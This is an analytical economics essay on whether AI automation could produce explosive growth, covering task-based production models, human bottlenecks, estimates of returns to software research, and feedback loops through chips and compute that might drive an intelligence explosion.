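Even heavy spending on machines can't keep growth explosive forever if some work always needs people. If machines can take over most tasks but not all, and the number of workers still doesn't respond to output, the remaining human tasks might limit the economy as land does, or they might hardly matter. The outcome depends mainly on whether the human tasks keep getting fewer.

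### Output as a bundle of tasks

In their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones describe output as a bundle of many different tasks. People do a fraction f of the tasks and machines do the rest. If all tasks matter equally, firms divide the workers L evenly among the human tasks and the capital K evenly among the others, which gives

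Y = A [(1 − f)(K/(1 − f))^ρ + f(L/f)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here ρ = (σ − 1)/σ as before, but σ now measures how easily one task replaces another. Values below 1 mean that tasks are complements: extra paint on a car doesn't make up for missing brakes. With σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to

Y = A / ((1 − f)²/K + f²/L).

Suppose A, K and L all equal 1 and f is one half. Output is 2, and workers earn half of it. If the number of machines then increases tenfold, output rises only to 3.6, and the workers' share of income rises to 91%. Even with unlimited machines, output could never exceed 4. Firms use far more machine tasks, but the price of those tasks falls so much that firms spend less on them in total. Human tasks therefore take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who studied it in live performance.

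Automating more tasks has the opposite effect on income shares. If machines take over half of the human tasks once the economy has its ten units of capital, output rises from 3.6 to 8.4 and the workers' share falls from 91% to 53%. These two effects can offset each other, which may be why more than a century of automation has not given nearly all income to the owners of machines.

If f stops falling, the human tasks limit how much extra machines can add to output. Output per person can then grow in the long run only as fast as technology, A, improves.

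If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, f never reaches zero, but the limit on output keeps rising. In the long run, output per person grows at x/(1 − σ), even if A is constant. With x at 1% and σ at 0.5, this is 2% a year. Growth can therefore stay exponential at an ordinary rate while machines take over nearly all tasks. This is another knife-edge case, because growth accelerates if x keeps rising and fades if x falls towards zero.

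If f reaches zero at some date, output becomes proportional to capital, as in any fully automated economy. Growth can then explode if machines also do all the research tasks.

### A hundredfold gain and how long it lasts

Erdil and Besiroglu ask how much output would rise if most tasks became practically free while a fraction f stayed human. They start with an economy that spreads its inputs evenly over all tasks. After automation, all of these inputs move to the tasks that machines can't do, and output rises by a factor of

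f^((1−ρ)/ρ), which is the same as (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5), the gain is 100-fold, made up of two tenfold gains. At this ρ, output is the reciprocal of the average of 1/X over all tasks, where X is the amount of each task that the economy completes. If nine tenths of the tasks become unlimited, their 1/X terms fall to zero, so the average falls to a tenth of its previous value and output rises tenfold. The workers who did those tasks then move to the remaining tenth, so each remaining task has ten times as many workers and output rises tenfold again.

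| Tasks that stay human | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ×2 | ×2.7 | ×4 | ×10 |
| 25% | ×4 | ×7.2 | ×16 | ×100 |
| 10% | ×10 | ×27 | ×100 | ×2,200 |
| 5% | ×20 | ×72 | ×400 | ×22,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that ρ would have to be below about −2 (σ below one third) to block massive increases in output. But with f = 0.1, their own formula still gives a 32-fold gain at ρ = −2, and a tenfold gain even if tasks can't replace each other at all. A high f would do much more to prevent a boom than a low σ, but they admit that they have no good information about f.

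The second tenfold gain depends on people changing jobs. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) does a similar calculation but keeps everyone in their current job, which reduces the exponent from 1/(1 − σ) to σ/(1 − σ). It assumes that AI becomes infinitely productive at all the cognitive work behind one third of US output. With σ at 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. It would rise by 78% if everyone whose work AI had taken over could do the remaining tasks equally well. The lower figure is better for the first few years, since accountants can't rewire buildings without retraining. The higher figure is better for later decades.

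A gain in the level of output can look like explosive growth if it happens fast enough. The next table shows the hundredfold gain spread over different periods. The last three columns assume that machines take over the same number of tasks each year, so f falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.1.

| Length of transition | Average growth | First year | Last year | Years above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
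| 10 years | 58% | 21% | 261% | 7 |
| 20 years | 26% | 10% | 110% | 5 |
| 50 years | 10% | 4% | 39% | 2 |

Growth speeds up along each of these paths because each task that machines take over is a larger fraction of the tasks left to people. An observer could easily mistake this for the start of hyperbolic growth. The acceleration ends when f stops at 0.1. With a constant number of people and σ below 1, output can then grow only through better technology. If human researchers are improving technology by 1% a year at that point, and β is 3.1 as in the US estimates, that rate halves in about 32 years, so a few years of explosive growth are followed by subexponential growth.

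Automation might boost research too. If research input also rose 100-fold and r is 0.32, technology and output would each eventually be about 4.4 times higher than otherwise. This is also a one-time gain, so growth still fades.

The assumption that automated tasks become free is strong. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI adds only nine times the present input, output can't rise more than tenfold even with full automation. In the example with f = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, reaching half of the hundredfold gain takes machines that do 81 times as much work as today's workforce. The United States has a workforce of about 165 million, so it would need about 13 billion digital workers. At $9,700 each, an estimate based on Nvidia's B200 chip, they would cost about $130 trillion, or roughly six times US output in 2019. The economy could pay for them out of its growing output, but probably not within the first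 few years, so the ten-year path in the table is less realistic than the longer ones.

### Would people keep any essential task?

So far we have assumed that f stops at some level. Restrepo (2025) asks in *We Won't be Missed* whether it would. In his model, either people or computers can do any task, but computers need α units of computing power to replace one unit of human work. He assumes that AI is advanced enough for α to be finite for every task, though it may be enormous for some, and that total computing power, Q, grows without limit.

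Restrepo calls a task a "bottleneck" if output can't keep growing unless the economy does more of the task or values it ever more highly. I will call these tasks essential instead, because machines may do them, and then they no longer hold back growth. Restrepo calls all other work "supplementary" and suggests crafts, hospitality and academic economics as examples.

The main result is that machines eventually take part in every essential task. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, the idea that people and machines should specialise in what each does relatively best. But if people alone did an essential task, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its value would rise until it was worth using computers for it, however many were needed. With σ at 0.5, a 32-fold increase in machine tasks relative to human ones raises the relative price of human tasks about 1,000-fold,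 so a machine that was 1,000 times too expensive breaks even. A low σ therefore makes the remaining human tasks more of an obstacle to growth, but it also increases the reward for automating them.

Supplementary work is rarer than the examples suggest. In the bundle that Aghion, Jones and Jones use, the value of a task whose quantity is fixed rises without limit as output grows, for any finite σ, so every task is essential in Restrepo's sense. A task can be left to people forever only if their desire for it stops rising as they get richer.

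Once machines can do all the essential work, output becomes a sum instead of a product. If all work is essential,

Y = A(Q + H),

where H is the computing power that it would take to replace all the human workers. People go on earning what it would cost to replace them, but H is fixed while Q grows, so their share of income goes to zero. Output eventually grows at the same rate as Q. The crossover is some way off. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the world's 3.6 billion or so workers are equivalent to 3.6 × 10^24, about 360 times the capacity of the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026. At the recent pace of one doubling every ten months, chips would catch up in seven years. If a brain performs 10^18 operations, the top of Restrepo's range, it would take 15.

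If computers also do the research, technology grows r times as fast as computing power, Q (with λ = 1), and output grows at (1 + r)g_Q. With r at 0.32, computing power has to grow by 23% a year for output to grow by 30%. Restrepo emphasises that this is fast exponential growth, not a singularity, which follows from the assumption that Q grows at a rate set outside the model. If the economy bought its computers with output, Q would be an accumulable input, the exponents would sum to 1 + r, and growth would accelerate.

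Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes a different assumption. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that machines find hard what people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room, and the reverse. Bara lets α be infinite for at least one essential physical task. If cognitive and physical work have exponents of 1 − b and b in production, output grows at

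g = (1 − b)g_Q + b(n + g_H),

where n is the growth rate of labour and g_H the rate at which workers get more productive. With b at one half, computing power growing at 20% and no change in workers or their productivity, output grows at 10% a year, and workers keep half of all income. This constant share comes from setting σ to 1. With σ below 1, physical work would absorb a growing share of spending, and growth would fall towards n + g_H, which is zero here.

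Bara also gives an example in which α is finite, and people keep doing physical work for 92 years because it needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work. The 92 years is wrong because the example treats 10^22 operations as the world's yearly computing capacity, when that is the capacity per second, and assumes a labour force of only about 500,000 people. With the right unit and 3.6 billion workers, the wait is 50 years if computing power grows at 20% a year, and 12 years if it grows at the recent pace of chips. There would already be enough computing power to automate cognitive work completely. Since that hasn't happened, something else must be holding automation back, such as not knowing how to build systems that can do the work.

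Restrepo argues that whether computing power or knowledge limits automation matters for the transition. If the limit is computing power, machines take over tasks gradually as it becomes cheaper. If it is knowledge, people keep doing a task until someone works out how to automate it, and then those workers' pay can fall suddenly.

### Weak links in American data

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. In their model, as in Restrepo's, people and machines can both do a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm automates a task when the machine's cost falls to the worker's, so it saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because productivity at the task now grows at the rate machines improve rather than the rate people do.

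ChatGPT, rather than hired research assistants, listed the essential tasks of each industry and estimated how far each task had been automated in each decade since 1950. The automated share of tasks in private business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In recent years the share was about 50% in retail and above 85% in computers and electronics. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace the share for private business would be about 82% in 2026.

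The 81% figure covers only tasks that already existed in 1950 and weights them equally, so it doesn't mean that machines do four fifths of what people now do at work. Still, it illustrates what Jones and Tonetti mean by weak links, since people do 19% of these tasks and receive 58% of the income.

With σ at 0.3, these numbers imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had automated nothing further after 1950, total factor productivity would have lost at least 87% of its later growth. Both results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true pace of automation was half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap in annual improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

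To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let output pay for research, which improves machines, which then take over more tasks. Whether this loop accelerates depends on a number Φ (phi), the percentage by which output per person eventually rises if total output rises by 1%:

Φ = r(θ_L + θ_K s/(1 − s)).

Here s is capital's long-run share of income, and θ_K and θ_L measure how much a 1% increase in ideas improves machines and people, respectively. Growth keeps accelerating if Φ is above 1, as with the sum of exponents. In one simulated economy, machines improve as they have in private business, and in another, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

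| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Initial growth | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do everything | Explosive, but only after more than 75 years | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always stay human | Falls to about 0.5% in the end | Falls to about 0.5% in the end |

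In the first economy, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For 75 years its path looks the same whether or not machines will ever be able to do the last 3% of tasks, so we could not tell from growth data which of these futures we are in.

Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and their value of 0.95 for Φ needs particular caution. It assumes that capital's long-run share is 0.36, but their formula for this share gives 0.41 with their published parameters, which would raise Φ to 1.13. Φ exceeds 1 when the share exceeds 0.38, and in their data the share was already 0.42 in 2023. Even the "slow" economy may therefore be above the threshold for accelerating growth, although with Φ so close to 1 this would make little difference for decades.

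The second economy starts from 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice the US rate since then. In a simple one-variable version of the model, starting from 2% instead doubles the time to infinite income. So 2060 is too early for an economy that is only now beginning to resemble the computer industry, though it could be too late if AI automates work faster than computers did. Bayesian Investor raises this second objection in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), responding to a version of the fast scenario in which growth reaches 13% in 2040, and expects at least 30% by then because automation will come earlier. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks that beliefs about weak links explain most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers.

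The disagreement is also about whether machines reach the break-even point gradually. Jones and Tonetti assume that they do, so automation never causes a jump in output. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a task suddenly goes from needing a person to being nearly free, which causes an enormous jump. Combine harvesters and spreadsheets are closer to the first assumption. A new AI model that can suddenly do a task for a hundredth of a worker's wage is closer to the second, provided there are enough chips to run it everywhere.

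### Automation that speeds itself up

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find much more explosive growth, although their tasks can be just as complementary. In their model, AI systems learn each task from data that is a by-product of doing it, whether people or machines do the work. Call-centre staff, for example, help train the systems that will replace them.

Suppose a machine's productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the data on that task and η (eta) measures returns to data. More productive machines make the task cheaper, so buyers use more of it, in proportion to productivity raised to the power σ. New data therefore arrives in proportion to D^(ση). If ση is below 1, data grows fastest in percentage terms where it is scarce, and tasks with little data catch up. If ση is above 1, the tasks with the most data pull further ahead, and some work can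 stay human forever. Farboodi and colleagues find that machines take over all tasks in the long run if σ is at most 1/η. This condition always holds when tasks are complementary (σ below 1) and returns to data are diminishing (η below 1).

When tasks are complements, the economy has to keep doing plenty of the work that machines are bad at. That work produces the data machines need to get better at it, which reverses the usual role of weak links.

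If the amount of capital is fixed, the process is slow. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the last. If it fell as 1/t, for example, going from 10% to 5% would take twice as long as going from 20% to 10%. Data that is useful for several tasks can speed this up, but it may also concentrate progress in a core of data-rich industries for a long time before the rest of the economy benefits. But if output can also be invested in more capital, income becomes infinite in finite time. According to Farboodi and colleagues, this happens even if tasks are strongly complementary, returns to data diminish steeply and machines wear out quickly.

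Growth explodes in this model but slows to 0.5% in Jones and Tonetti's economy with 3% human tasks. The results differ because enough data here makes machines arbitrarily productive at every task, and data never wears out. The value of σ can't explain the difference. If even one task couldn't be learned from data, human labour would limit growth again. The model also assumes that work leaves usable records, which is plausible for call centres and driving but less so for a one-off business negotiation.

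### How complementary are tasks?

Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Gechert and colleagues, reviewing many studies, put this at 0.3, Alwyn Young recently put it at 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval put it at 0.5 to 0.7. Firms can replace labour with capital by using more of the tasks machines already do or by handing human tasks to machines. The estimates may include both, while σ between tasks covers only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits and use 0.3.

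They also look at what the economy pays for computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet computers' share of income in US private business rose only from 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, the large fall in the price of computing should have raised the share. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, though the figures date from 2024 and miss most of the recent spending on AI.

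The count of automated tasks gives another check on σ, because automation should have raised output more if σ is higher. By ChatGPT's estimate, the human share of tasks fell from 67% to 19% between 1950 and 2023. With σ at 0.3, this should have made labour about six times as productive, close to the actual figure of 5.4 times. With σ at 0.5, it should have made labour more than twelve times as productive, so everything else that affects productivity would have had to get worse over those 73 years. Either σ is near 0.3 or ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation. If the true pace was half as fast, σ could be well above 0.5.

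Even the lowest of these values would allow a large boom if people kept only a tenth of the tasks. But we can't estimate from existing data how many tasks people will keep, because that depends on what future machines can do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For instance, computers invert matrices instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

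### Preferences and laws

Some tasks may stay human even if machines can do them better. People might want a human therapist, teacher or musician because the human presence is part of what they are buying. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. Few parents would refuse the best available diagnosis for a sick child because it came from a machine. In the model, a preference for people only raises α, since computers have to provide enough extra quality to compensate.

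This argument is convincing for medicine but much less so for sport, where the point is to see what people can do. Whether such services slow growth depends on how spending on them responds as everything else becomes more abundant. Suppose people spend 20% of their income on human services whose quantity is fixed, while everything else grows by 30% a year. If σ is 1, the share stays at 20% and output grows at 24%. If σ is 0.5, the share passes 70% by the time everything else has increased tenfold, after about nine years, and growth has fallen to 9%. Consumers then have the same amount of human services as before and ten times as much of everything else, but growth is low because they now value services such as concerts and conversation so highly relative to goods.

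Laws can have the same effect. Erdil and Besiroglu mention rules that might keep AI out of courtrooms, or out of hospitals unless a person supervises it. Such rules often require people to do only part of the original work. If a doctor has to spend a tenth of the usual time checking each AI diagnosis, the same number of doctors can handle ten times as many patients before the rule becomes a limit.

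They think it unlikely that regulation will prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for relaxing it would be so large and every major country would have to resist them. They cite England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out of the country anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up. But those bans tried to stop technology from spreading abroad. A rule that a judge must be human is much easier to enforce, since a verdict from a machine has no legal force, and the judges who benefit from the rule would have a say in whether to keep it.

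## AI research with a limited stock of computing power

AI research may be one of the first kinds of work to become fully automated. No law requires people to do it, it takes place almost entirely on computers, and programs can check many of its results. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that AI companies have unusually good data on this work because it is their own, and that automating it would give them a large advantage over competitors. The paper's 22 authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both trying to automate AI research.

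An automated laboratory could improve its software much faster than its hardware. A better program can replace the old one within weeks and run on the same chips, but more chips require factories that take years to build. Over a year or two, computing power (usually called compute) is therefore close to an input that can't be accumulated, like land in a farming economy. Software can still accumulate, because better AI systems can produce further improvements.

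### The condition with fixed hardware

Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, measured by how much research one chip can do in a day, and let C be the number of chips. If AI systems do all the research, research input is R = CA, so software that is twice as efficient provides twice as many automated researchers. The ideas equation becomes

g_A = θ(CA)^λ A^(−β) = θC^λ A^(λ−β).

Since C is fixed, progress speeds up only if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. With λ = 1 and r = 1.25, each doubling of A takes 1.74 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many automated researchers are available, so it takes 87% as long. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research as the one before and 19% longer.

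The threshold of 0.68 for a fully automated economy applies to d, the returns to physical inputs, in the condition d + r > 1. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips accumulates no physical inputs, so d is zero and r alone has to exceed 1. The r of 0.32 used to calculate the economy's threshold is also a different quantity, the response of the whole economy's productivity to research of every kind.

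As in the wider economy, being just above or just below the threshold makes little difference at first. With λ = 1, once software has improved a thousandfold, progress is 1.9 times as fast as at the start if r is 1.1, and 0.46 times as fast if r is 0.9. Automation would also cause a jump in research input, whatever r is. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 to do a day of a researcher's work. That would equal 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower, while the leading companies employ thousands. Software could therefore still boom if r is slightly below 1.

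Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same condition but points out that it describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI systems in this model become more numerous but not cleverer. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, since a laboratory could also work on making them cleverer.

### Estimates of software returns

r is defined the same way as for the whole economy, as the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input, provided both rates are steady. For example, r is 2 if software doubles twice while the number of researchers doubles once.

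The figures in the table come from Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) and Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The two figures for image recognition come from separate analyses.

| Software | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Image recognition, cost of training | 1.4 | not given |
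| Image recognition, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced the later estimate for image recognition and the higher one for language models in 2025. They measured research input by counting the people who had published in each field. This count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, which biases the estimates of r if their number grew at a different rate from the number counted.

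Tadepalli's estimate, published in October 2026, uses the number of staff at AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. It infers software growth mainly from prices. After allowing for better hardware, the compute needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. This is the right kind of efficiency for the model, because it determines how many automated researchers a chip can run. This measure alone would give an r of about 1.4. But it comes from a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli averages it with three estimates based on the cost of training, which lowers r to 1.07.

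A more serious problem with most of these estimates is that compute grew enormously in the same years, and some new methods help only when models are very large. Estimates that attribute those gains to software overstate what r would be with fixed hardware. But most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, and including these would raise r.

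Chan and colleagues calculate what Ho and Whitfill's results would mean if research were fully automated. Averaged over three fields of AI, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. If software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. In the equation, efficiency becomes infinite two months later. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, even though people working in parallel normally duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

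### When experiments need compute

Researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of its models. Most of the rest went to experiments. Automated researchers would have to share chips with these experiments.

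Suppose research input depends on the number of automated researchers, N, and the number of experiments, E, as

R = N^(1−κ) E^κ.

If E is fixed and N rises in proportion to A, then progress accelerates only if (1 − κ)r > 1. With r at 1.5 and κ at 0.4, (1 − κ)r is 0.9, so progress slows down.

Whether E is fixed depends on how much compute an experiment needs. Better training methods let a laboratory reproduce last year's model with less compute. If last year's model is good enough for testing new ideas, the same chips can run more experiments, and the condition is again r > 1. But if a useful experiment needs nearly as much compute as training the newest model, better methods improve the result of each training run without increasing the number of experiments.

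In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research compute and research labour from changes in their relative price. Compute and labour were substitutes in the specification that measured compute in calculations, but complements in the one that measured it in experiments at the scale of the largest models.

An invented example shows how the same data can support both. Suppose the price of a calculation halves relative to wages, and a company responds by buying four times as many calculations per researcher. That implies a σ of 2. But if a useful experiment also takes eight times as many calculations as before, experiments have become four times as expensive relative to wages, and the company runs half as many per researcher, which implies a σ of 0.5.

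If compute and labour are substitutes, a growing number of automated researchers can make up for a fixed number of experiments. If they are complements, the fixed number of experiments limits research input, and progress eventually slows even if r is well above 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues also leave the question open. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in very large models, but they can already predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones, and automated researchers might get better at this.

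Fixed compute could also reduce the value of new ideas once researchers have found them. As an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues consider a model in which AI capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is the compute used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold. Raising A further has no effect unless T also rises. They don't claim that AI works like this, but they accept evidence that past improvements in algorithms have helped large models more than small ones.

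### Enough researchers and enough tasks

The condition r > 1 applies once machines do all the research. Tadepalli asks whether progress can keep accelerating while people still do some of the research and the numbers of people and chips are fixed. He models research as a set of complementary tasks, a fraction f of which only people can do. Better software lets each chip do more work on the automated tasks (efficiency) and lowers f (capability).

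If only efficiency improves, human tasks limit research input to at most L × f^(−1/(1−σ)), where L is the number of human researchers. They place the same kind of limit on the wider economy. If only capability improves, compute limits research. A laboratory with 1,000 people and enough chips to do the work of 9,000 more never has the equivalent of more than 10,000 researchers, because automating more tasks only spreads the same chips more thinly. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth in a semi-endogenous model, because only efficiency gains increase the number of automated researchers here.

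Progress keeps accelerating only if both kinds of returns exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / g_R, and

capability returns = rate at which f shrinks / ((1 − σ)g_R).

The table gives efficiency returns as 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling removes about 60% of the work still left to people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the rise in the time horizon to software and the rest to compute. With σ at 0.61, this gives capability returns of 3.45.

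To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80%, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the input ranges are partly a matter of choice. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving. Both returns exceeded 1 in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

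The capability estimate may be too high. It implies that the human share of AI research falls about twelvefold a year from software and compute combined. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. The remaining share fell from 99% to 74%, a pace that would halve it in a year. Using that pace in Tadepalli's formula lowers capability returns from 3.45 to about 0.96. Five months of data from one company is weak evidence, and AI systems may be able to do more than their developers let them do unsupervised. Still, the figures are reason to doubt that capability returns are safely above the threshold.

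The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training. If that limits research, progress could slow down even with both returns above 1.

### A minimum time for each improvement

The equations so far let improvements follow one another more and more quickly. Ord calls the time between one improved system and the next the generation time. If each improvement is finite, software can become infinitely good by a finite date only if infinitely many generations come before that date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. If it has a minimum above zero, a singularity is impossible, however quickly the improvements grow in size.

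Once the minimum applies, the pattern of growth depends on how much each generation improves A. If each generation adds the same amount to A, growth is linear. If each multiplies A by the same factor, growth is exponential. If that factor keeps rising, growth remains superexponential, but A is finite at every date.

The calculation in which progress becomes ten times as fast within 17 months depends on short training runs. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose each training run doubles efficiency once and can't take less than three months. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4, and every later one takes three. Software then improves 16-fold a year, compared with about sixfold at the start, and the tenfold speed-up never happens. If the minimum is one week instead, the speed-up still happens within 17 months, because the doubling time at that point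 is still about two weeks.

Laboratories might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. More efficient training would also let a shorter run reach the same level of performance. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach could go.

Even with no minimum generation time, growth can be superexponential without reaching infinity, as in Ronald Lee's population model. Ord gives the example

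dA/dt = kA log A,

where the standard equation has a power of A in place of A log A. Whether software would become infinitely good therefore depends partly on an equation that economists chose for convenience.

### When output buys better chips

Compute is fixed only for a few years. AI systems could also design better chips, and the income they earn could pay for more chips. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates how strong each of these loops would be if machines did all the work. For chip technology, r is about 5 if research input includes equipment as well as people. Counting only the part due to people's work lowers it to 3. Better chips also allow more capable models, which might double r to 6. But improvements are getting harder to find, so Forethought settles on about 4. Making chips with robots should have returns above 1, because twice as many robots can build twice as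 many factories and may also improve the designs.

Forethought, in what it calls a rough note, puts the chance of accelerating progress at 50% from software alone, 75% with chip design added, and 90% with chip production as well. It simply adds the r values of the loops involved and checks whether the total exceeds 1.

A laboratory with two technologies, software S and chip quality H, shows why adding works. Research input is proportional to S × H, so it grows at g_S + g_H. If AI systems do all the research on both, steady growth requires

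g_S = r_S(g_S + g_H) and g_H = r_H(g_S + g_H).

Adding the two equations shows that growth can be constant only if r_S + r_H is exactly 1. Above that, it accelerates. If AI has an exponent of only m in chip research, because people still do most of it, the condition for acceleration becomes

r_S + m r_H > 1.

Suppose r_S is 0.9 and r_H is 5. Without AI in chip research, the sum is 0.9 and progress fades. With m at 0.05, the sum is 1.15 and progress accelerates. A little automation in chip research matters this much because returns there are so high. If r_S were 0.7, the same m would give a sum of 0.95, and m would have to exceed 0.06 for progress to accelerate.

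Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for any number of research sectors. It uses a table that records how much a 1% improvement in one technology raises the yearly additions to another. For the two-sector example, with λ = 1 and m = 0.05, the table is:

| 1% improvement in | Extra yearly additions to software | Extra yearly additions to chip quality |
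|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.89% | 0.05% |
| Chip quality | 1% | 0.85% |

Every entry in the table is at most 1, so neither technology could sustain an acceleration by itself. The two can sustain one together if the table's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the additions respond when both technologies improve in the proportions that reinforce each other. It is 1.09 here, and 0.89 if people do all the chip research.

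More capable AI also raises output, which pays for more compute and data, which make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a sum over these feedback loops that must exceed 1. One loop runs through research on algorithms. The others run through output, which buys compute and data for training as well as compute for research. Output can mean the output of the whole economy or the revenue of one company. The revenue loop is already operating, although investors still fund most of AI companies' spending.

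In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. This depends on several assumptions:

- The six years begin when machines do all software research. At Anthropic, they completed about a quarter of research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026.
- Recent trends in AI progress are a good guide to research returns. Compute was growing several-fold a year while these trends developed, so they may overstate what software research achieves by itself.
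- Returns stay high enough as software and chips approach their physical limits.
- Higher output turns into research and equipment without long delays, and nothing sets a minimum generation time. This is a stronger assumption for chip factories than for software.
- The remaining human tasks don't hold research back. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks leave the result intact if automation advances fast enough.

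Some of these can fail without preventing a boom. For instance, a minimum generation time rules out the singularity, but growth could still be very fast by the sixth year. The simulation provides stronger evidence for the loops reinforcing one another than for any particular date.

### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would already keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In past data, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research input have both grown about threefold a year, so doubling research input roughly doubles efficiency (a return to research of about 1). AI progress would therefore sustain itself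 if a 4.5-point gain doubled the amount of effective research, which means an increase of about 15% per point.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would require about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

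The next table shows how much this conclusion depends on the inputs. Each entry is the strength of the loop, which has to exceed 1. The last column uses another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
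| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 12 times | 1.01 | 2.12 |

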